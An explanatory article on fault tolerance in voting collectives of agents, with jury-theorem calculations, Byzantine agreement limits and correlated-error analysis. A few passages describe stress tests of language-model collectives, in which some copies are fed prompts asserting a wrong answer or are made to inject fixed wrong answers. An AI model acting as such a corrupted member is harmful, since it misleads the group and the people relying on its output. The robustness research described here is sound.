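# Fault tolerance in multi-agent collectives: how random, stuck and consistently wrong agents degrade group performance

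## Collectives of agents and the ways a member can fail

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep doing its job after some of its parts have broken. In a collective, the parts are agents, such as jurors, robots in a swarm, trained classifiers or copies of a language model. Their choices combine into one outcome, which determines whether the group succeeds or fails. A broken agent can do almost no harm or a great deal, depending mostly on what it does instead of its job and on how the group combines its members' choices.

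An example collective has eleven members, each an agent that answers the same series of questions. Each question has two options, A and B, one of which is correct. Every member casts one vote per question, and the option with more votes becomes the group's answer. A healthy member does its task as intended but can still make mistakes. Its accuracy, p, is the probability that it picks the correct option, and this only needs to be above chance, which is one half when there are two options. If p is 0.8 for all eleven members and three of them then break, the fault share f, the fraction of members that have failed, is 3/11, or about 27%.

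With two options and eleven votes, one option always gets a majority, meaning more than half of the votes. With three options, the votes might split 5, 4 and 2, so no option has a majority. The option with five votes still has a plurality, meaning more votes than any other option, and many groups let a plurality decide.

Tumer and Wolpert, in *A Survey of Collectives*, define a collective somewhat more narrowly, as a system in which each agent tries to optimise a private utility function and a "world utility" measures the performance of the whole system. The eleven voters fit this definition if the world utility is the share of questions that the group gets right. Tumer and Wolpert also want a collective to be robust, meaning that its performance should not depend on what any small subset of its agents does, because in a large group some agent will always be malfunctioning.

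### Five kinds of failed member

A random member picks an option by chance, whatever the question. With two options, it is right half the time, and *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) uses this 50% voter as its fully random agent. Two such members disagree on half of all questions, and when they do, their votes cancel.

A stuck member makes the same choice on every question, so it is right only when that choice happens to be correct.

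A consistently wrong member picks a wrong option on every question. A member can't miss every two-option question by accident, so something in or behind it has to track the right answer. *Consensus learning* (2024) defines a "perfectly Byzantine" participant as one that knows the correct label of every input and always returns the wrong one. Experimenters can also create the fault by hand. In a test in *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), three randomly chosen members of a nine-member team of small language models replaced the final answer in every message they shared with a fixed wrong one and claimed that it was correct. A member whose output is only reversed is a milder case. *Test-Time Collaborative Classification over Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) includes such a sign flip among its fault models. Flipping the output of a member that is right 80% of the time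 leaves one that is right 20% of the time.

A silent member casts no vote or takes no action. In a vote, this seems to do the least harm of any failure, since it only reduces the number of votes and makes ties possible. It can do more harm where members rely on one another. *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2024) describes three pursuers chasing a prey, each with a limited communication range. When the middle pursuer fails, it can no longer move, perceive or send messages, and the other two lose contact with each other because their messages had gone through it.

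A Byzantine member may behave in any way, including telling different things to different members. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease on unreliable computer components. It describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree by messenger whether to attack, while traitors among them can send any message to any general.

Suppose the correct answers to three questions are A, B and A. The members might then vote like this:

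| Member | Question 1 (A is correct) | Question 2 (B is correct) | Question 3 (A is correct) | Accuracy in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, p = 0.8 | A | B | B | 80% |
| Random | B | B | A | 50% |
| Stuck on A | A | A | A | the share of questions whose answer is A |
| Consistently wrong | B | A | B | 0% |
| Silent | no vote | no vote | no vote | none |
| Byzantine | A to some members, B to others | B to all | no vote | no fixed value |

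The healthy, random and stuck members each answered two of the three questions correctly, so three questions are far too few to tell them apart. A hundred questions would distinguish the healthy member from the random one fairly well, but accuracy alone might still not distinguish the random member from the stuck one. If A and B are correct equally often, both score about 50, and the stuck member can be identified only because it answers A every time.

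The effect of a stuck agent therefore depends largely on whether the questions vary. Some collectives face the same question repeatedly, such as a swarm of robots choosing the better of two sites. While the answer stays the same, a robot stuck on the worse site does the same damage as a consistently wrong member, and one stuck on the better site is always right and looks like the best member of the group. If the worse site then becomes the better one, the first robot becomes right and the second wrong, though neither has changed its choice.

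The counting rule can also make a silent member equivalent to a stuck one. The generals in Lamport and colleagues' algorithm need some order to follow when none arrives, so they treat a missing message as "retreat". A vote count that uses this rule treats every silent member as stuck on "retreat".

A Byzantine member gains little from its extra freedom when a single counter reads one ballot from each member. On a two-option question, no ballot hurts a majority vote more than a wrong one, so the consistently wrong member is already the worst case, at least if the counter keeps no record that a spell of good behaviour could improve. The freedom matters when every member keeps its own tally. Suppose the ten other members split five to five, and the Byzantine member sends A to half of them and B to the rest. Five members then count six to five for A and the other five count six to five for B,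 so the collective has no common answer.

A few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and Lamport and colleagues argued that in that case neither plan could be called bad. That argument does not apply to the eleven voters, because one of their options is wrong. When the healthy members are closely split, a failed member can tip the group into choosing it.

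Writers on language models have since broadened the term. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) count as Byzantine any agent that passes on unreliable information in some round. They divide these agents into adversarial ones, which ignore the protocol and may send conflicting messages, and faulty ones, which follow the protocol but err. Taken literally, this definition makes a healthy member with an accuracy of 0.8 Byzantine after its first mistake. The older sense is more useful for working out what a group can survive, because it separates ordinary error from unrestricted behaviour.

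### Condorcet's jury theorem

How good is the group of eleven before anything breaks? The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the theorem that answers this in 1785. If an odd number n of members each pick the correct option with probability p, independently of one another, the majority is correct with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

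Each term is the probability that exactly k members are right, and the sum covers every k that makes a majority. The theorem has two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes as competence (every member has the same accuracy, above one half) and independence (one member being right does not change the probability that any other member is right). When both hold, P rises toward 1 as the group grows.

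For eleven members with accuracy 0.8, the sum runs from six correct votes to eleven and comes to 0.988. The fault-free group therefore errs on about one question in 86, compared with one in five for a single member. Any damage from failed members is measured as a drop from this 98.8% baseline.

The reason that size helps shows up when two members join a group of n. Their votes change the result only if the old group stood one vote from the edge: both newcomers are right and rescue a narrow loss, or both are wrong and spoil a narrow win. Writing m for (n + 1)/2, the smallest majority, the net gain is

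$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{n}{m}\,\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^m (2p-1),$$

which is positive exactly when p exceeds one half. Going from nine members to eleven at p = 0.8 adds only 0.8 of a percentage point, since nine already reach 98.0%. Weak members need far more company. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a group passes 80% at 17 members if p is 0.6, at 71 if p is 0.55, and only at 1,771 if p is 0.51.

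When each member is right less than half the time, adding members makes the majority less accurate, by the same formula. Eleven members who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only about 25% of the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that this can happen when a system asks a language model the same question many times and takes the most common answer. If the model is usually wrong on that question, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win.

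An average accuracy can hide such questions. Sasahara and colleagues compare two panels of fourteen advisers, both with a mean accuracy of 0.7. If the advisers' accuracy is 0.7 on every question, the majority is right 93.8% of the time. If it is 0.51 on half the questions and 0.89 on the others, the majority is right only 76.5% of the time. The 98.8% for the eleven members likewise assumes an accuracy of 0.8 on every question, not just on average. It matters less whether all members are equally accurate. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, cites a 1989 proof that the approach to certainty requires only that the members' average accuracy be above one half.

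Independence is the more fragile condition, because members that share evidence or training data tend to err together. For example, *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used a majority vote of three classifiers, with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%, to identify speakers at city council meetings. The vote was right 87.7% of the time, which the paper describes as consistent with Condorcet's prediction under weak positive correlation. But three independent classifiers with those accuracies would have reached about 94%, so the vote achieved only a small part of the improvement expected under independence.

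The theorem also implies that a dissenting vote is poor evidence of a fault, and may be the correct one. When eleven healthy members each have an accuracy of 0.8, they all vote alike on only about 9% of questions. By Sasahara and colleagues' formula, at least two members are on each side in 68% of votes. Engineers who run the same computation on several processors, by contrast, can assume that all the sound ones give the same output, so they can suspect any processor that disagrees.

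### Learning, reward and adaptation

Unlike these members, a learner changes its choices in response to a reward, a number that scores how well a choice turned out. A simple learner keeps an estimated value V for each option. After choosing an option and receiving a reward r, it replaces V with V + α(r − V), where α is a small step size, and it then tends to choose the option with the higher estimate. With α at 0.1, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a reward of 1 and falls to 0.45 after a reward of 0. Computer scientists call the general method reinforcement learning.

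A member's reward can score its own answer, or it can be shared, with every member receiving the same number for the group's result. A shared reward targets the right goal but gives little information about any one vote. In the healthy group of eleven, a member's vote decides the outcome only when the other ten split five to five, which happens on 2.6% of questions. On all the others, the member would have received the same reward however it voted.

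Both of these are outcome feedback, which shows how good a choice was. Designers sometimes substitute a signal that shows only how many members agreed with the choice. *Multi-Agent Learning with Cooperation-Driven Optimization Dynamics* (2026) studies learners whose group score depends on how well they match the majority's prediction, and notes that when enough agents pick the wrong class, the score penalises those that picked the right one. Among eleven healthy members, this would happen on roughly one question in 86. Failed members make it more frequent, so the signal becomes less reliable when the group needs it most.

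In a collective with failed members, adaptation is any learned change that alters how much their failure affects the group's performance. For example, the vote counter can learn to give some votes more weight than others while the members go on voting as before. One voting scheme in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* gave nearly random agents a weight close to zero, and the result stayed the same however many of them joined.

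Healthy members can also adapt by changing what they do once others have failed. A plain vote leaves little room for this, because a member that already answers as well as it can still has only one ballot, however much it is rewarded. Adaptation can help more where members' actions are added together, or where one member can take over another's work.

Karge's model falls between these two cases. Its agents never get better at the task. Each uses feedback on its past answers to estimate its own accuracy, and votes only if it is confident enough that this accuracy exceeds one half. An agent that starts with no opinion about its accuracy and then gets three answers right and two wrong puts the probability that its accuracy exceeds one half at about 65%. It would vote if the threshold were 50% and abstain if it were 75%. The learning happens inside the members, but the effect is similar to having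 a vote counter drop unreliable voters.

Finally, teams can adapt during training, before any real failure. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, train teams on a shared reward while a separate learning program chooses when to make one member malfunction. That member then acts either at random or in the most damaging way the program can find, and the others learn to cope. Shi and colleagues instead pick the member and the moment at random, so that a team cannot prepare for the loss of one particular member at a particular time.

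## How many failed members a vote can absorb

By Condorcet's theorem, the fault-free group of eleven is right 98.8% of the time. Each failed member removes a vote that was probably correct. Some kinds also cast a wrong vote in its place, and how often they do so largely determines how many the group can tolerate.

### Thresholds in a large group

Luck hardly matters in a very large group, so averages decide the outcome. Suppose that a healthy member is right with probability p and a failed one with probability q. If a fraction f of the members has failed, the expected share of correct votes is

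$$(1-f)\,p + f\,q .$$

The actual share of correct votes varies around the expected share from question to question. When members vote independently, its standard deviation is at most 0.5/√n for n members, which is 15 percentage points for eleven members and half a point for 10,000. A large enough group is therefore almost always right if the expected share is above one half, and almost always wrong if it is below. *Voting in Search of the Public Good* uses the same logic to defend majority rule among voters and legislators.

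Requiring the expected share to exceed one half, and solving for f, gives the largest fault share that the vote can absorb:

$$f < \frac{p-\tfrac12}{p-q}.$$

For random members q is one half, so the right-hand side equals 1 and the vote tolerates any fault share below 100%. The expected share of correct votes is then (1 − f)p + f/2, so random members shrink the correct option's expected lead but can't reverse it. With p at 0.8, the expected share is 65% when half the members are random and 53% when nine in ten are.

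However, a small lead is useful only in a large group. Under the normal approximation in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, a group in which 90% of members are random needs more than 700 members, about 70 of them healthy, to be right 95% of the time. Seven healthy members voting without any random ones would be right more often.

For consistently wrong members q is zero, and the condition becomes

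$$f < 1-\frac{1}{2p}.$$

The limit for consistently wrong members is 37.5% of the group when healthy members have an accuracy of p = 0.8, and 16.7% when p = 0.6. At p = 0.8, 1,000 healthy members cast about 800 correct votes, 300 more than half. Each member that becomes consistently wrong removes 0.8 of a correct vote on average, so 375 failures use up the surplus. Even if healthy members were always right, the group could absorb only just under 50%.

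A group's fault-free accuracy is a poor guide to this limit. If 10,001 independent members each have an accuracy of 0.55, their majority is almost never wrong, so the group looks as dependable as one with much more accurate members. But its limit is only 9.1%, and once 1,000 of its members are consistently wrong, the majority is right only about 15% of the time.

Members whose votes are merely reversed do less harm. Reversing the votes of a member with accuracy p gives it an accuracy of q = 1 − p. Each reversed member cancels one healthy member on average, so the limit is one half of the group for any p.

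The effect of stuck members depends on the question. If they are all stuck on A, the limit on questions whose answer is B is again 37.5% at p = 0.8. Above that limit, a large group answers A to nearly every question and is right about as often as A is the correct answer. If half of the stuck members answer A and half answer B, their votes cancel and the healthy members decide the result, however few of them remain.

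### The eleven members with faults

A group of eleven is too small for averages to determine whether the vote is right, but small enough to calculate the probability exactly. The table gives this probability when healthy members vote independently with an accuracy of 0.8. The stuck members all repeat the same option, which is correct on half of the questions, and a coin flip breaks any tie.

| Failed members | Silent | Random | Stuck on the same option | Consistently wrong |
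|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.7% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 96.8% | 95.6% | 91.4% |
| 3 | 96.7% | 94.9% | 89.8% | 79.7% |
| 4 | 96.7% | 92.3% | 78.8% | 57.7% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 88.7% | 63.1% | 26.2% |
| 6 | 94.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 0% |

When four members have failed, the result of the vote depends on how many of the seven healthy members are right. All seven are right on 21.0% of questions, six on 36.7%, five on 27.5%, four on 11.5%, and three or fewer on the remaining 3.3%.

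If the four failed members are silent, seven votes remain and the correct option needs four of them, which it gets on 96.7% of questions. If the failed members are consistently wrong, all eleven votes count and the correct option needs six votes from the seven healthy members. It gets them on 57.7% of questions.

When four members are stuck on one option and that option is correct, they supply four votes and the group needs only two more, which it gets 99.96% of the time. When the option is wrong, the group needs six of the seven healthy members to vote correctly, which happens 57.7% of the time. Averaged over the two cases, the group is right 78.8% of the time.

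Four random members might contribute anything from no correct votes to four. The healthy members then have to supply the rest:

| Random members that are right | How often | Healthy votes needed | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 6 of 7 | 57.7% |
| 1 | 4/16 | 5 of 7 | 85.2% |
| 2 | 6/16 | 4 of 7 | 96.7% |
| 3 | 4/16 | 3 of 7 | 99.5% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 2 of 7 | 99.96% |

Weighting each chance by how often it applies gives 92.3% for the group with four random members. Random and stuck members are each right half the time. The group scores 13.5 points lower with four stuck members only because they always vote together, whereas four random members are all wrong at once on only one question in sixteen. If two members were stuck on A and two on B, the group would be right 96.7% of the time, the same as if all four were silent.

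When six of the eleven members fail, the healthy ones are in the minority. If the six are consistently wrong, they outvote the healthy members every time and the group is never right. If they are stuck on A, they also decide every vote, and the group is right on the half of the questions whose answer is A. If they vote at random, they are usually split. For example, exactly three of them are right on 31% of questions, and the group then needs three of the five healthy votes, which it gets 94.2% of the time. Over all possible splits, the group is right on 84.0% of questions.

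That is still better than one healthy member alone. With a seventh random member the group falls to 78.4%, and it would do better to let any single healthy member decide, if it could identify one.

When four of eleven members are consistently wrong, the group is right only 57.7% of the time, even though their 36.4% share is just below the large-group limit of 37.5%. A larger group with the same share is more accurate, at about 82% with 364 consistently wrong members among 1,001. Above the limit, accuracy falls as the group grows, from 26.2% with five consistently wrong members in eleven to almost zero with the same share in a group of 1,001.

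### Odd and even groups

The silent column falls only at every other step. The 2013 simulations in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* showed the same pattern. In them, groups of one to ten identical agents, each 61.9% accurate, voted on a two-option problem, with results averaged over 30,000 votes. The groups improved as they grew, but a group with an even number of agents did no better than the group with one agent fewer.

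The thesis proves that the two accuracies are equal. A member that joins an odd group can change the result only by turning a one-vote win or a one-vote loss into a tie. If the enlarged group has 2k members, either tie has k correct votes and k wrong ones, with the newcomer wrong in the first case and correct in the second. The two cases are equally likely when all members are equally accurate. The coin flip then turns half of the former wins into losses and half of the former losses into wins, so the group's accuracy stays the same.

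A member that joins an even group, by contrast, breaks ties that a coin flip would otherwise decide. It improves the group if its accuracy is above one half and leaves it unchanged if it votes at random. One random member among the eleven therefore does the same damage as one silent member, because its vote changes the result only when the other ten are tied, and a random vote then has the same effect as a coin flip.

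In the thesis's next simulations, one good agent, right 76.9% of the time, voted with a growing number of bad agents, each right 51.8% of the time. The results were averaged over 50,000 votes. With equal weights, the group was right much less often than the good agent alone. Its exact accuracy, calculated from the individual accuracies, is 64.4% with one bad agent, 65.2% with two, 62.1% with three and 62.8% with four. The group does slightly better with two bad agents than with one, and with four than with three, because an odd number of bad agents makes the total even, and a coin flip then breaks any tie. Adding another bad agent replaces the coin flip with a vote that is right slightly more often.

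Since the bad agents' accuracy is above one half, adding enough of them would restore the group's lost accuracy. An equal vote needs nearly 400 agents at 51.8% to match the good agent on its own. In a second run, with bad agents at 57.6%, about eighteen are enough. The large-group result that weak but better-than-random members do no lasting harm is therefore true, but of little use to a group of five or ten.

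Giving the good agent's vote more weight protects it from being outvoted. One scheme weighted votes in proportion to the ability scores behind the simulated accuracies. This gave the good agent the weight of four bad ones, so three bad agents could never outvote it and four could at most tie it. Another scheme weighted each vote by the logarithm of the agent's odds of being right, which gave the good agent the weight of almost seventeen bad ones. Both schemes assume that whoever counts the votes already knows each agent's ability, which they would normally have to learn.

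The thesis also reversed the experiment, adding good agents to a single bad one. All the schemes performed alike whenever the number of good agents was even, because the bad agent affected the result only when the good ones were tied, and its vote then decided the outcome whatever its weight.

### More than two options

With two options, all members that are wrong on a question vote for the same answer. If there are more options, their votes can split, and the correct answer can then win a plurality even when most members are wrong.

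A group of 30 members votes on five options. The healthy members have an accuracy of 0.6 and spread their mistakes evenly over the four wrong options. If ten members fail, the 20 healthy ones cast, on average, twelve votes for the correct option and two for each wrong one. When the ten failures are aligned, they all vote for the same wrong option, which then also has twelve votes. Aligned failures therefore tie with the correct option when they make up one third of the group, and in a large group they win once their share exceeds one third.

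To tie the vote, failed members who scatter their votes evenly over the wrong options must be twice as numerous as those who all choose the same one. If 20 of the 30 members fail, the ten healthy ones cast six votes for the correct option and one for each of the four wrong options. The failed members add five votes to each wrong option, so every option has six. If fewer than two thirds of the members fail, the correct option still leads.

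For m options the general limits depend on the healthy members' lead d, the difference between the share of their votes that the correct option gets and the share that any one wrong option gets:

$$d = p-\frac{1-p}{m-1}, \qquad f_{\text{aligned}} < \frac{d}{1+d}, \qquad f_{\text{scattered}} < \frac{d}{d+\frac{1}{m-1}} .$$

For two options, both limits reduce to 1 − 1/(2p). With ten options and p still at 0.6, the limit for scattered failures rises from 66.7% to 83.3%, because their wrong votes spread over more options. The limit for aligned failures, which all support the same wrong answer, rises only from 33.3% to 35.7%.

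These limits assume a plurality rule and evenly spread mistakes. When half of the members have failed in a scattered way, the correct option wins with 30% of the votes, against 17.5% for each of the others. A group that required a majority would stop getting an answer once a sixth of its members had failed this way. If one wrong option is so tempting that all the healthy members' mistakes fall on it, and the aligned failures support it too, the limit drops from one third to one sixth, the same as with two options.

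### A limit on every rule that counts only answers

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Consensus Trap* that when more than half of a group's members have failed, no counting rule can recover the right answer if it uses only final answers and treats all members and all answers alike. Their result covers groups in which every healthy member is right and all the failed members, which they call corrupted, give the same wrong answer.

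They ask two things of a rule. Under minority corruption, when fewer than half of the members are corrupted, it must pick the correct answer with a probability above one half. Under slight majority corruption, when the corrupted members have only just become a majority (six of eleven, for example), it must pick the correct answer with a probability of at least one half. The proof shows that these demands conflict. For eleven members it runs as follows:

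1. Let A be correct, with six healthy members voting A and five corrupted ones voting B. The corrupted members are a minority, so the rule must pick A with a probability above one half.
2. Swap the two answers on every ballot, so that six members vote B and five vote A. A rule that treats answers alike must now pick B with a probability above one half.
3. A rule that treats members alike must do so whichever six members vote B.
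4. Now let A be correct again, but with six corrupted members voting B and five healthy ones voting A. The ballots are the same as in step 3, so the rule picks B with a probability above one half and the correct answer with a probability below it.

Any rule that tolerates corrupted minorities therefore can't tolerate slight corrupted majorities. The reverse is possible but useless. For example, a rule that always chose the less popular of two answers would tolerate six corrupted members out of eleven but fail with five.

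The theorem's conditions also suggest two possible ways around its limit. A group can give more weight to members with better records, so that they can prevail even when they are in the minority. It can also use more than the members' final answers. *The Consensus Trap* tests a method in which members take turns writing one shared solution, so that a healthy member can correct a mistake before there are final answers to count.

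*The Consensus Trap* shows how abruptly a vote can fail. Five copies of a language model voted on reasoning problems, and some of them received a private prompt stating that a particular wrong answer was definitely correct. With Llama-3.3-70B, on a task of tracking seven shuffled objects, the vote was right 93.0% of the time with two such prompts and 0.8% with three. Llama-4-Scout's accuracy on the same task fell only from 95.3% to 92.2%. Its copies mostly ignored the prompt, since accuracy was still 78.1% when all five received it. The number of failed members is therefore at most the number someone has tried to corrupt, and can be far lower.

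### With and without a trusted counter

Engineers usually state fault tolerance as a number of failures, t, rather than a share. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) gave the standard rule that 2t + 1 copies of a program can mask any t failures if the system takes the majority output. After t failures, the other t + 1 copies still give the correct output and form a majority. Eleven copies can therefore mask five failures of any kind.

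If a copy can fail only by stopping, and the others can detect that it has stopped, t + 1 copies are enough to tolerate t failures, so eleven copies can tolerate ten. Every output that arrives is correct, so the system can use any of them.

Both counts assume that all healthy copies give exactly the same output, which amounts to setting p to 1. At p = 0.8, five consistently wrong members reduce the accuracy of the group of eleven to 26.2%, even though eleven equals 2t + 1 for t = 5. The rule is also a worst-case guarantee. Schneider notes that a system might keep working after more than t failures, and the vote of eleven mostly does with six random members.

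The 2t + 1 rule also requires someone trustworthy to count the votes. If members keep their own tallies, a Byzantine member can make those tallies differ, so the healthy members must first agree on how each member voted. Lamport and colleagues reduce this to a problem in which a commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one he sent.

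If one of three generals is a traitor and messages carry no signatures, no procedure can guarantee both that loyal lieutenants obey a loyal commander and that they act alike. Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, and the second lieutenant, a traitor, tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant must attack, because he has to obey a loyal commander. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The first lieutenant receives the same messages as before, so he must attack again. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must follow his order to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) summarizes the problem as the traitor telling each honest party that the other one is the traitor.

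The impossibility extends to larger groups by a simulation argument. If some procedure could handle t traitors among 3t generals, three generals could use it by each simulating t of them. A single traitor among the three would control only t of the simulated generals, so the procedure would bring the two loyal generals to agreement, which is impossible. A group therefore needs at least 3t + 1 members to withstand t Byzantine ones. Lamport and colleagues show that approximate agreement, such as getting loyal generals to attack within ten minutes of one another, requires just as many members.

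In a group of four generals, the loyal ones can still agree on a decision if one general is a traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true versions and at most one false one, so he follows the true order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and report accurately, so they have the same three versions and reach the same decision, even if those versions conflict.

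For more Byzantine members, the procedure repeats this relaying in further rounds, and the number of messages grows quickly. A group of eleven can withstand three Byzantine members, since the minimum size is 3 × 3 + 1 = 10, but settling what a single member voted can take up to 5,040 messages.

If orders carry signatures that nobody can forge, a lieutenant can no longer misreport an order, and the lieutenants can catch a commander who signs two conflicting orders by comparing them. The commander's problem is then solvable for any number of traitors. *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017) distinguishes this from the problem in which every member starts with a value of its own and must end with that value if all healthy members share it. Signatures make this second problem solvable only while fewer than half of the members are Byzantine. If five of ten members sign A and the other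 five sign B, either half could be the healthy one.

All of these procedures assume a limit on how long a message can take. Without that limit, a slow member looks the same as a silent one, and no procedure that avoids random choices can guarantee agreement if even one member is faulty. *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) cites this result among the basic limits on collective computation.

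Healthy members can agree on a tally and still reach the wrong answer. Lamport and colleagues note that when an input device is faulty, their solution ensures only that every processor uses the same value, which may be meaningless. With three Byzantine members among the eleven, the unsigned procedure gives all the healthy members the same list of votes, but the three can still all vote wrong, and the majority is then right 79.7% of the time. With signatures, the healthy members can agree on the list even when five of the eleven are Byzantine, but if those five all vote wrong, the majority is right on only 26.2% of questions.

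## Why a majority collapses when members fail in the same way

In the cases so far, failed members stayed failed and healthy ones erred independently. In many collectives, however, members answer most questions well but fail together on a few, because they read the same false document, learned from the same data or find the same step hard. On those questions the group does as badly as if most of its members were consistently wrong, although none has a poor record overall.

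### A common cause of error

Suppose that on a fraction q of questions, a common cause raises every member's error rate from p₀ to r. (In the limits for permanently failed members, q was a failed member's accuracy. From here on it is the frequency of the common cause.) Apart from this cause, members err independently. Let H(x) be the probability that most of n independent members are wrong when each errs at rate x, which is Condorcet's formula with x in place of p. The group's error rate is then

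$$(1-q)\,H(p_0) + q\,H(r).$$

Suppose each of nine members errs on 20% of ordinary questions (p₀ = 0.2), and a common cause affects one question in twenty (q = 0.05), raising each member's error rate to 90% (r = 0.9). The majority then errs on 2.0% of ordinary questions and 99.9% of affected ones. Its overall error rate is 6.9%, more than three times the rate without the common cause, while a single member's error rate rises only from 20% to 23.5%.

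| Members | Majority error without the common cause | Majority error with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 14.7% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 5.0% |

Adding members to the group removes independent errors but not shared ones. On a question affected by a shared error, most members are probably wrong, so a larger group is more likely to get it wrong, and the overall error rate can't fall below about 5%.

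This floor exists only because r is above one half. If the common cause raised each member's error rate to only 0.4, a majority vote of the nine members would be wrong on 3.2% of questions, and that of a large enough group would almost never be wrong.

A common cause also changes what a wide margin is worth. Without it, nine members who all agree are wrong about four times in a million. With it, the nine members' votes look like this:

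| Split of the votes | How often it occurs | How often the majority is then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 14.7% | 13.2% |
| 8 to 1 | 30.6% | 6.3% |
| 7 to 2 | 29.6% | 3.0% |
| 6 to 3 | 17.2% | 2.8% |
| 5 to 4 | 7.9% | 20.4% |

A unanimous vote is more than four times as likely to be wrong as a six-to-three vote, because a common cause of failure is the only likely way for all nine members to be wrong at once.

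This matters to anyone who can check only some of the results. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) works through the same nine-member model with a common cause on 10% of questions and a checker that errs 2% of the time. At r = 0.8, checking the votes that split six to three or closer lowers the group's error from 11.6% to 7.9%, while checking the same number of votes at random lowers it only to 9.1%.

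At r = 0.9, the close votes are no longer the best ones to check. Checking them gives an error rate of 10.0%, compared with 9.4% for random checks and 6.7% for a rule that starts with the unanimous votes. Using that rule requires knowing q and r, which a real system would have to estimate from questions with known answers. The checker must also be unaffected by the common cause. If it always errs when the cause is present, checking every vote at r = 0.8 gives an error rate of 11.8%, slightly worse than checking none.

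### Effective votes

Researchers usually summarise shared error by the correlation between pairs of members. If two members each err on a fraction a of questions, and both err on a fraction b, their error correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{b-a^2}{a(1-a)},$$

which is 0 for independent members and 1 for members that always err together. In the nine-member example a is 23.5% and b is 7.9%, against 5.5% for independent members, so ρ is only 0.13.

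The correlation converts into an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The formula goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. It gives the number of independent members, n_eff, whose share of wrong votes would have the same variance across questions as that of n correlated members. At ρ = 0.13, nine votes count as 4.4 independent ones, and no number of votes can count as more than 1/ρ, or 7.7.

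Pairs of members don't reveal everything about a group, however. Here are two groups of three members, each answering 100 questions:

| Questions on which | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| all three are right | 48 | 52 |
| exactly one is wrong | 48 | 36 |
| exactly two are wrong | 0 | 12 |
| all three are wrong | 4 | 0 |

In both groups, every member is wrong on 20 questions and every pair is wrong together on four, as expected if their errors were independent. The correlation is therefore zero, and the formula gives each group three effective votes. But the majority is wrong on four questions in Group 1 and on twelve in Group 2. Group 2 would be better for someone who could tell which member to believe, because at least one of its members is right on every question.

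Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more members, the individual error rates and pairwise correlations together do not determine how often all members are wrong at once.

The gap can widen as the group grows. If a common cause makes every member wrong (r = 1), the chance that all are wrong never falls below q. But that chance shrinks toward zero as members join if the same pairwise correlation comes from a shared difficulty that varies smoothly from question to question, as in a standard statistical model that Chen uses for comparison. Measuring only pairs would not distinguish the two cases.

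### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several programmers independently write a program from the same specification, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The method relies on different programmers making different mistakes. The best-known test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

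Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The experimenters told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it was accepted. The experimenters then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

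Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the tests. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 such tests, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence by a very large statistical margin. On two tests, eight versions failed.

Eight is well short of a majority of 27, so a vote of all the versions would have been right every time. Few projects can pay for 27 versions, but we can also use the published counts to calculate how a vote of three would have done. Averaged over all possible trios, at least two of the three versions fail together on about 37 tests in a million. A single version fails on about 700 on average, so voting cuts failures roughly nineteenfold. If the versions had failed independently, the trios would have failed on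 about one test in a million, so assuming independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles themselves, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, overlooked one of the two ways this can happen. That mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Versions from both universities shared faults, so having different teachers and classmates had not prevented them.

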